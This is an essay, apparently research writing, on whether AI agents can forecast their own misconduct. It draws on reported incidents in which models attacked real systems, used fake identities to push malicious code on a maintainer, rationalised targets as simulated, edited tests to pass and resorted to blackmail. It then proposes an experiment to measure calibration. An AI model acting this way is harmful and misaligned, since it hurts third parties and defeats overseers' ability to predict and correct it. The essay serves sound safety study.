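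Anthropic first wrote that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

The original explanation doesn't fit Opus 4.7, which recognised that the company was real. It assumed that the company was a permitted target, partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

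The research model's run shows how having no permitted way to end a task can affect what a model does. Its target ran for only 24 hours, and when the target disappeared, the model looked for it on the open internet. Anthropic replayed the run with new instructions that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model ended the task within four turns in every replay that began when it discovered the target was gone. It did so within ten turns in 40% of the replays that began later, when it was debating whether the internet was real. This fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 cheated far less when it could flag a task for a person.

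In the original run, the research model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped attacking the company, which may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions in about 43% of runs. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

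### Changing the evidence

Anthropic studied the Mythos 5 run most closely. Its researchers cut the record of the run at a chosen point, edited the evidence in it, and let the model continue for five turns. They did this many times.

At one of these points, the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers added signs that it was dealing with a real system, such as details of a genuine security certificate. With these signs, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it took out-of-scope actions in about 45% of replays both with and without them. In one replay, it wrote that the site looked like either a real one or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

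This partly reverses the hypothesis, because the model's words reflected its environment but its actions did not. A developer who read that the target might be real and expected the model to stop would have overestimated the effect of the new evidence.

The reversal is only partial because the model was describing its situation, not forecasting its behaviour. Whether a target is real is also not the kind of affordance the hypothesis concerns. It determines whether an attack hurts anyone, but the agent has the same tools and needs the same number of steps either way.

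Mythos 5 took some account of whether its target was real. In another version, the researchers added a line saying that the server was a live machine on the public internet, not a replica. The model then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it. An agent that stops only when it is certain that its target is real would behave this way. Such an agent could go from thinking "probably simulated" to thinking "possibly real" without changing its actions.

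The model also judged the same evidence differently outside the task. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each command from the run, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly reached that judgment for only 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the period when it was debating whether the system was real.

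A copy that forecasts from a description is in much the same position as the copies that saw each output alone. It may correctly judge that the evidence points to a real company and expect the agent to notice. To forecast well, it would have to predict how the agent will interpret that evidence after hours of work on a plan that depends on the company being simulated.

Anthropic also looked for signs of what the model believed, using a tool that turns its internal activity into a written description. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, the description indicated that it was real. But the tool's descriptions can contain fabrications, and Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

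### How reminders fade

In another set of replays, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a rule instead of evidence. A user message reminded it that only the machines, services and accounts named in its task were in scope, and that it should not touch others. The researchers varied how many of the model's turns came between the reminder and the point where they resumed the run.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
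|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The odds of stopping were about 13 times lower after three turns than immediately after the reminder. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth, and suspects that models continue a course of action partly because they have already been following it.

The table may exaggerate how fast reminders wear off in ordinary use. The turns after an earlier reminder seem to have come from the original run, so the model was reading a record in which it appeared to have already ignored the reminder. In a live run, if a reminder immediately stopped the agent 90% of the time, only one run in ten would continue past the reminder.

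Even so, forecasts could be too optimistic if a rule's influence fades during a run. Someone who asks for a forecast usually puts the rule and the question close together, as in the condition where the model stopped 90% of the time. An agent at work may have read the same rule hundreds of steps ago. If the agent forecasts as though the rule will stay equally strong throughout the run, it will overestimate how often it complies.

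### Why answers during a task are not forecasts

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. The figure later jumped to about 40%, after the software condensed the record of the run for a second time.

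Unlike self-forecasts, these answers were about the state of the world, not the model's future actions, and the model gave them after it had chosen a plan. Even honest answers can reveal little about what the model would have predicted before it started. The answers also changed a great deal within a single run, so a developer who asked only once could have got a very different answer depending on when they asked.

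Mythos 5's answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when the researchers presented the question as a private note that operators would not read. When it acknowledged possible harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or scale back. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less.

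The research model gave the answers that come closest to forecasts. When Anthropic asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, the model indicated in 225 of 300 responses that it would not attack a real target. In 210 of those 225, it then carried on with the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do.

The prediction may still have been correct. When Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model stood down in every replay. It stood down in 14% of replays with a neutral opening, and in none with an opening that called the situation simulated. So the model could have known how it would act if it believed the situation was real, without knowing how rarely it would believe that. In 75% of replays of its earlier debate about the internet, it concluded that everything was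 simulated.

Before the run, it would have been more useful to ask how likely the model was to attack a real system if someone accidentally left the internet connection open. The assessment includes no such forecast.

### The UK incident

In the same month as Anthropic's first disclosure, AISI found that agents in its own tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of capture-the-flag exercises with seven models, which AISI had deliberately given internet access. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted outside its task on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43 with Mythos 5.

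In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Here, too, the intended route was blocked in some runs, because the instructions mistakenly put a network the agent needed off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of ten such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI doesn't think this mistake fully explains the incident, because in some runs agents acted outside their task even though they had everything they needed to solve it as intended.

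In October 2026, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of what the model said and did. Järviniemi was also the first author of *Propensity Inference*, the experiment with 12 factors. A long run can contain more text than a model can take in, so the software periodically has the model replace the record with a summary and continue from that. The researchers made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and worked from it. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

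The researchers had the model continue the task from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

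An instruction therefore changed the model's behaviour far more than 16 facts about the maintainer did. A copy of Mythos 5 could have forecast the model's actions almost correctly from the rules in the summary alone, but it would have been badly wrong if it had relied on its own judgement that the attack would harm someone.

Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparations for an attack as continuing, so these figures don't mean the model completed an attack each time. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) adds that because the questions and the task runs were separate, not every trial involved the model receiving a warning and then ignoring it. This makes the comparison more like a test of forecasts, in which one copy of the model answers and another acts. But the copy that answered had read a summary of the work so far, and the researchers asked it about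 harm and scope, not about what it would do next.

The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package by the original route. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic added its line to the latest output, before the model had committed to the plan, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary of an attack that was already under way. XenoSpectrum's account of Anthropic's October assessment supports this explanation, reporting that recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by Tech Times UK, Mythos 5 stopped unprompted in 2% of replays from the middle or later stages of the attack and, in a separate test, in 5% of replays with added evidence that the developers were real.

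Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven in AISI's main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's answers as a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human developers keep such files. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They suspect, on what they call indirect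 evidence, that training rewarded reasoning that helped models finish tasks.

### Practical barriers

The researchers also built 100 simulated exercises to see whether the behaviour was more widespread. In each one, the agent had already failed several times and could attack an outsider unrelated to its task. The table shows how often models tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider and, when they didn't, the main explanation found in their reasoning.

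| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
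| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two rows matter most for forecasts. Neither model delivered anything, so a forecast of 0% would have been right for both. But GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited obstacles, such as difficulty getting an account, while Opus 5.5's mostly cited harm or the limits of its task. If those reasons are accurate, removing the obstacles could raise GPT-5.5's delivery rate and leave Opus 5.5's at zero. GPT-5.5 could then be wrong to keep forecasting 0%.

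Many runs contained a mix of reasons, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues did not vary the barriers, so the predicted rise remains untested.

This experiment also showed how little earlier tests had revealed. Before releasing Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had rated the model's alignment as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In the experiment, Opus 4.8 attempted delivery much less often, though it often ran out of space for text before the exercise ended. In its September assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents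 had made the company less certain.

### Evaluation awareness

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect both what it does and what it forecasts. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which introduced the blackmail scenarios that Blandfort and Pawar later used, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider in its reasoning whether its situation was real or a test. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was a test.

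The runs were grouped by what the model concluded, so this comparison doesn't show that the conclusion caused the difference. In *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, telling Opus 4 outright that it was in an evaluation hardly changed its behaviour. Perhaps whatever led the model not to blackmail in some runs also led it to write that the situation was a test.

Opus 4 misbehaved more when it wrote that its situation was real, but in the 2026 incidents Mythos 5 attacked real people and wrote that they were simulated. The two models suspected different things. A model that thinks someone is checking its conduct has a reason to behave well, while one that thinks its targets are imaginary has less reason to hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measured the two suspicions separately.

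In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. They were fabricated in these exercises, so its 32% rate of attempted delivery may not show what it would do on the real internet. For the Claude models, the concern was that they might suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less.

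Anthropic and AISI interpret that improvement differently. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic cites better alignment training as a possible cause, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. In Anthropic's own simulated version of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, against roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

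Järviniemi and colleagues advise against excluding runs in which a model writes that its targets are simulated as harmless role play, because the models in the real incidents wrote the same thing and were wrong. They cite OpenAI's finding that reasoning of this kind appeared in 0.76% of its internal traffic outside tests.

Anthropic (2026) followed up its agentic-misalignment study with simulations of models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. The researchers were looking for misconduct, so their examples show what models can do under controlled conditions, not how often they do it in ordinary use. They also cite a real case in which a volunteer for matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed.

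More recent figures suggest that evaluation awareness is increasing. For Anthropic's system cards, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity looks for signs that the model treated an audit as a test and let this affect a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't report whether awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct a measured rate for the effect of awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

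Evaluation awareness could be especially misleading in a test of the hypothesis, because changing an affordance may also change how suspicious the model is. Suppose the invented coding agent never edits test files when it suspects an evaluation, but otherwise edits them in 4% of runs when they are locked and 30% when they are writable. If writable files look like bait, it might suspect an evaluation in only 20% of the locked runs but 80% of the writable ones. Researchers would then measure edit rates of 3.2% with locked files and 6% with writable ones. Unlocking the files would appear to multiply the odds of an edit by 1.9, although it multiplies them by 10.3 when the agent isn't suspicious. The agent's forecasts of 5% and 6% would look fairly accurate in the evaluation but badly understate the effect of the lock in ordinary work.

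A model may also give a low forecast because it thinks the question is a test of its character. Or its forecast may be correct for ordinary work but appear wrong because the researchers measured its behaviour in an evaluation that it recognised. In the example, an agent that forecast 4% and 30% would seem to exaggerate its misconduct.

Asking a model to forecast its actions could itself make it more likely to conclude that it is being tested. Mythos 5 seldom mentioned an alignment test while it worked, but when AISI's researchers asked it afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, 45% of its answers identified the exercise as an alignment test. A request for a forecast may likewise lead the model to reason about why it was asked. The copy that forecasts would then be reasoning about an evaluation, while the copy that acts is reasoning about how to finish its task.

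## How a test could show calibration

Researchers could combine existing methods into an experiment that varies an agent's commitments and affordances independently and compares its forecasts with the effects. Nobody has run this experiment, but the invented coding agent, whose instructions always forbid editing the tests, can illustrate it.

### Four conditions

Researchers would vary an affordance and a commitment. The affordance is whether the agent can edit the test files, which would be either writable or read-only. The commitment is a promise, "I will not edit the tests", which a copy of the agent wrote earlier and researchers would paste into the prompt in half of the runs. This gives four conditions. Every run would start from the same saved state with the same model and software, and a program would check afterwards whether the test files changed.

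Statisticians call this a factorial design. Its main advantage is that every run provides evidence about both changes. With 200 runs per condition, researchers can compare 400 locked runs with 400 writable ones, then split the same 800 runs by whether the prompt contained the promise. They can also see whether the promise has a larger effect when the files are writable.

Some of the environments already exist. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues have released the code for their seven tasks, including the software that scores each run. Zhong and colleagues have also released their code. In separate experiments, they varied access to the tests and the wording of the instructions. In their read-only condition, they restored any edited tests before scoring, so an edit could not affect the score, whereas the invented lock only adds a step to making one. Researchers would have to choose one of these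 affordances and describe it accurately to the model.

Separate copies of the model make the forecasts. Each reads about one condition and estimates how likely it is to edit the tests during a run. It sees only one condition because asking the same copy twice can change its answer. The copies that do the task never see the question.

The question also has to name the action precisely. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by modifying tests, while GPT-5 and o3 made substantial use of four methods. Researchers should therefore ask separately whether the agent will modify the tests and whether it will cheat in any way.

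### Two sensitivities

The formula for affordance sensitivity is:

affordance sensitivity = change in forecast log-odds ÷ change in behaviour log-odds, when only the affordance changes

Commitment sensitivity is the same ratio when only the commitment changes. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). A sensitivity of 1 means the model forecast the size of the effect correctly, and 0 means its forecast didn't change. A value above 1 means the model overestimated the effect, and a value below 0 means it forecast a change in the wrong direction.

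Suppose that the promise lowers the invented agent's rate of editing writable tests from 30% to 20%, and its forecast from 6% to 1%.

| Condition | Measured rate | Log-odds | Forecast | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked, no promise | 4% | −3.178 | 5% | −2.944 |
| Writable, no promise | 30% | −0.847 | 6% | −2.752 |
| Writable, promise | 20% | −1.386 | 1% | −4.595 |

Unlocking the files raises the behaviour's log-odds by 2.33 and the forecast's by 0.19, so the affordance sensitivity is 0.19 ÷ 2.33, or about 0.08. The promise lowers the behaviour's log-odds by 0.54 and the forecast's by 1.84, so the commitment sensitivity is 1.84 ÷ 0.54, or about 3.4. The agent's forecast therefore underweights the lock by a factor of about twelve and overweights the promise by a factor of more than three, as the hypothesis predicts.

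The fourth condition has both locked files and a promise. If the promise has the same effect on the odds as it does with unlocked files, the agent will edit the tests in about 2.4% of runs. A very different rate would mean the two changes interact, and researchers would have to report the lock's effect separately with and without the promise.

The ratio becomes meaningless when behaviour barely changes. Suppose another affordance raises the measured rate from 10% to 11% while the forecast rises from 5% to 6%. The sensitivity is 1.8, but it would have been −1.7 if the second measured rate had been 9%. With 100 runs per condition, each rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the difference between 11% and 9% is within sampling noise.

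Researchers should therefore always report the two changes separately, and calculate the ratio only for affordances with a clear effect on behaviour. They should use half of the runs to pick those affordances and the other half to measure their effects. Otherwise they will tend to pick affordances whose effects look larger than they are by chance. An exaggerated effect on behaviour makes the ratio too small, which would wrongly favour the hypothesis.

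Forecasts of exactly 0% cause another problem, because zero has no finite log-odds. Blandfort and Pawar's smaller models usually forecast 0%. If some forecasts are above zero, it helps to average the probabilities from many sessions before converting them to log-odds. If every forecast is zero in both conditions, researchers can instead ask the model which condition makes an edit more likely. The reply gives the direction of the expected effect but not its size.

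### Why a good average is not enough

Researchers can use the Brier score to expose a forecast that is right on average but ignores the lock, such as the constant 17%. They count each run as 1 if the agent edited the tests and 0 if it didn't, subtract the forecast, square the result and average over all runs. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast, locked / writable | Brier score | Affordance sensitivity |
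|---|---|---|
| 4% / 30% | 0.124 | 1.00 |
| 17% / 17% | 0.141 | 0 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.147 | 0.98 |
| 5% / 6% | 0.153 | 0.08 |

Even perfect forecasts score 0.124, because nobody can predict which individual runs will contain an edit. The constant forecast scores worse than that but better than the forecasts of 1% and 9%, which capture the lock's effect almost exactly. The Brier score penalises those two forecasts for being too low overall. It is the better measure for a developer who wants to know how often the agent will misbehave, and the sensitivity is better for one who wants to know whether locking the files is worthwhile.

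A forecaster can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forecasters could predict when finetuning a model on a dataset would make it more deceptive, sycophantic or otherwise misaligned. GPT-5.6 Sol and a simple statistical model trained on earlier outcomes received the same four numbers summarising each case. They ranked the cases almost equally well, with discrimination of 0.785 for Sol and 0.801 for the statistical model. But Sol's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.206, against 0.134 for the statistical model. Misalignment rose in about 22% of cases, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17, which is better than Sol's score.

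### How many runs

The number of runs depends mainly on how rare the behaviour is. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation for the number of runs per condition is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives 29 runs per condition for 4% and 30%, but about 765 for 1% and 3%, although the odds still triple. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this kind of calculation.

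The approximation is too optimistic for small experiments. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the approximation, with fewer than a few hundred data points. With 29 runs per condition, an exact test would detect the difference between 4% and 30% only about two-thirds of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes nearly 40 runs per condition.

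Measuring the size of the effect takes many more runs. With 29 runs, there is a 31% chance that the agent won't edit any locked tests, which would leave the odds ratio undefined. Even with typical results, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 1.4 to 77. For the invented agent, affordance sensitivity could then be anywhere between 0.04 and 0.6. With 200 runs per condition, the range narrows to between 0.06 and 0.12, if the researchers have measured the forecasts precisely.

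Measuring the average forecast precisely takes far less computation. If forecasts vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, 100 sessions per condition give a standard error of 0.07 for the difference between two average forecasts. That is small enough to distinguish the invented agent's change of 0.19 from no change.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, but repeated runs on one project tend to resemble each other. Suppose researchers run each of 20 projects ten times, and the correlation between runs on the same project is 0.2. The 200 runs then contain about as much information as 71 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluations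 are 40% to 60% too small.

### Controls

A low affordance sensitivity has several possible causes, and researchers need additional conditions to tell them apart.

Testers should check that the model noticed what the environment allows. After a copy of the model has given its forecast, they can ask it whether the agent will be able to change the test files, and what the agent would have to do first. They also need to check what the acting agent noticed, because Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether their agents had noticed some features of the environment and ignored them, or had never noticed them. If the agent never tries to open a test file and never reads the file's permissions, the lock on the test files can't have influenced it.

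Irrelevant edits to a scenario show whether a forecast responds to what the environment makes possible or just to new text. Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, varied a scenario's date and the names of the tags around the model's reasoning. In the coding task, researchers could make a documentation folder writable instead of the tests. If this raises the forecast as much as making the tests writable does, the model is probably reacting to the word "writable".

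Researchers still have to run the agent with the edit they consider irrelevant, because people can misjudge which edits matter. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a short function, then added a request for three variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_". The model predicted that this wouldn't affect whether it used a loop, since variable names don't require one. But the number of answers with a loop rose from two of five to all five.

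The test should also vary how much information the copies receive. One group could read a short summary, another the agent's full opening prompt, and a third the record of a run up to the moment before a likely edit. Zeng and colleagues used a similar method to create training data. They had another model pick a point in an agent's run and edit the text there, aiming either to change the agent's later behaviour or to leave it unchanged. They then replayed the run from that point to check whether the edit had the intended effect. The edits could be of any kind, so the results don't isolate the effect of affordances, and their published benchmark doesn't cover tools or long interactions.

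For each condition, researchers should also ask the generic-agent question and collect forecasts about the tested agent from other models, because both did at least as well as self-forecasts in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

Two further checks test the experiment itself. Researchers can split the runs from a single condition into two groups and compare them as if they came from different conditions, which should show no effect. They can also remove every tool that can write to files. An agent that understands it has no such tools should forecast almost no edits, so if its forecasts don't fall, the question or the description is probably flawed.

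Evaluation awareness is harder to control. Researchers can record how often the agent mentions a test in each condition, but excluding the runs where it does isn't a complete solution. If writable files make agents suspicious, the unsuspicious runs left in the writable condition may be unusual in other ways. It is better to use file permissions that look ordinary in both conditions and check that suspicion is about equally common in each. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with a harmless choice, where a suspicious agent has nothing to hide.

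### What each result would mean

The hypothesis has several versions, and the same experiment could support one and refute another.

| Version of the hypothesis | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts ignore affordances and follow commitments | Affordance sensitivity near 0, commitment sensitivity well above 0 | Affordance sensitivity clearly above 0 |
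| Forecasts give affordances too little weight compared with commitments | Affordance sensitivity below 1 and below commitment sensitivity | Affordance sensitivity near 1, or at least as high as commitment sensitivity |
| The model doesn't know about the affordance | Sensitivity rises to about 1 when the description states the affordance | Sensitivity stays low although the model describes the affordance correctly |
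| The model makes an exception for itself | The lock changes its forecast for AI agents in general but not for itself | The lock changes both forecasts equally |
| The model can't foresee how a run will develop | Sensitivity is near 1 just before the decision but low before the run | Sensitivity is equally low at both points |

If the forecasts' sensitivities to commitments and to affordances were both near zero, the forecasts would respond to neither, which would refute the claim that they follow commitments. If both were 0.5, the model would underestimate both effects by half, so it would not be neglecting affordances in particular. The forecasts would not be useful in either case, and a developer would need a different remedy from the one the hypothesis suggests.

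A statistically insignificant change in the forecast doesn't show that the sensitivity is zero, because the experiment may have been too small. Researchers should decide in advance what counts as negligible, for example a sensitivity below 0.25, and claim support for the strongest version of the hypothesis only if the whole confidence interval lies within that range. They should also test several kinds of affordance. An agent might correctly forecast the effect of losing a tool, which limits what it can do, but miss the effect of needing two extra approvals, which only slows the permitted route.

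### Forecasters that a self-forecast must beat

Several methods predict a model's behaviour without asking it. The simplest is to assume that nothing will change, which can be hard to beat. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared this assumption with a method OpenAI uses before releasing a model. They took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often those replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

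Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For misbehaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption mainly where rates had changed substantially, in eight of 11 such categories.

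A forecaster that ignores affordances predicts that an agent will behave the same way when they change, which amounts to predicting an affordance sensitivity of zero. That forecaster would look excellent if researchers tested the agent mostly on affordances that hardly affect its behavior, so the test has to include some that affect it substantially.

The simulation's largest error was in predicting how often some models would use their web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the environments had matched. They also warn that they haven't shown that the method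 can handle a sudden change in a model's affordances, since old conversations may contain no situation in which a new tool matters.

Simulations of this kind could still make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5% of both the real and the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the runs from ordinary evaluations.

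Another method estimates risks that are too rare to appear in a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful output, even if it hadn't yet done so. They found that the riskiest prompt's probability, p, grows predictably with the number of prompts. Their formula treats −log(−log p) as a linear function of the logarithm of the number of prompts.

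Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces the behaviour 0.01% of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 0.1% of the time. The line then predicts about 0.56% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 2.1% for the riskiest in 100,000. Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000. For chemical and biological misuse, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

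This method could estimate how often an agent will edit tests across a million projects like those already tested. It assumes that the new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it can't predict what happens after a developer unlocks the files in every project.

Developers can also train a separate model to make the forecasts. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) did this for two small reasoning models. The forecaster reads one run, including the model's reasoning, and predicts either how likely the model is to repeat its answer or how much removing part of the prompt would change that answer. It was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same runs, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. The second task is similar to predicting an affordance's effect, though removing a sentence from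 a logic puzzle doesn't change what a model can do.

Levy and colleagues' forecaster did worse when they started it from a randomised network instead of the tested model's own. To show that the model has special knowledge of itself, they would also have to compare its network with an equally capable one from another model.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that describe a model's internal activity help Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether an edit to a prompt would change that model's behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The tools often detected both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never reported that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict their own behaviour, and these did about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the text alone.

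In *Alignment Forecasting*, models were worse than chance at predicting how finetuning would change them (discrimination of 0.448). Chen and colleagues caution that these models were weaker than the outside forecasters, which scored between 0.48 and 0.65 without special training. Forecasting was hard for all of them, so the result isn't good evidence of a particular weakness in self-knowledge.

An affordance test should compare the agent's self-forecast with at least three others: a forecast of no change, one from a capable outside model that reads the same description, and one from a statistical model fitted to the agent's behaviour under other affordances. The no-change forecast matters because, if edits change a model's answers only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues score models by how much they improve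 on the best rule of this kind.

### What past behaviour cannot settle

There are also theoretical limits on what anyone can infer from an agent's record. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that always picks the action it expects to work best, based on an internal model of cause and effect. An observer can see the agent's decisions and their results but not the model.

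In one example, an AI system has learned exactly how well two treatments work for patients whose blood pressure varies naturally. Doctors then want to use it for patients on a separate drug that holds their blood pressure at one value. Two internal models fit everything an observer has seen of the system, but one would lead it to choose the first treatment for these patients and the other would lead it to choose the second. The system's record therefore can't show which treatment it will choose, however long the record is.

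Bellot and colleagues work out when an observer can rule out an action. In a simple case with two options and two possible results, the observer can be sure that the agent will prefer option A to option B in the new conditions if

P(new condition and good result, under A) + P(new condition and bad result, under B) > 1

where both probabilities come from the agent's past environment. In the medical example, the sum is 0.6 for one treatment and 0.2 for the other, so the observer can't rule out either. Neither probability can exceed the share of past cases in which the condition held. If it held in half of them or fewer under each option, the sum can't exceed 1, and the record never settles the matter.

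Bellot and colleagues also show that if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed, but not how, an observer can't rule out any action. Records from several environments narrow the possibilities. These results assume that the agent consistently maximises something, which may be a poor description of current language models.

If the coding agent has encountered writable tests only in certain projects, those projects may differ in other ways, such as how hard their bugs are. That is a reason for researchers to decide at random when the tests are locked. They can then measure the lock's effect directly, but only for the locks and projects in the experiment.

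An agent's forecast of its own actions could in principle be more accurate than an observer's in new environments, because the agent contains whatever internal model guides those actions and the observer doesn't. To test this, researchers could hold back an entire kind of affordance. They might compare the agent's forecasts with its behaviour for tool access and friction, and fit the rival forecasters to the same results. Every forecaster would then predict the effect of an auditor, which the agent has never encountered.
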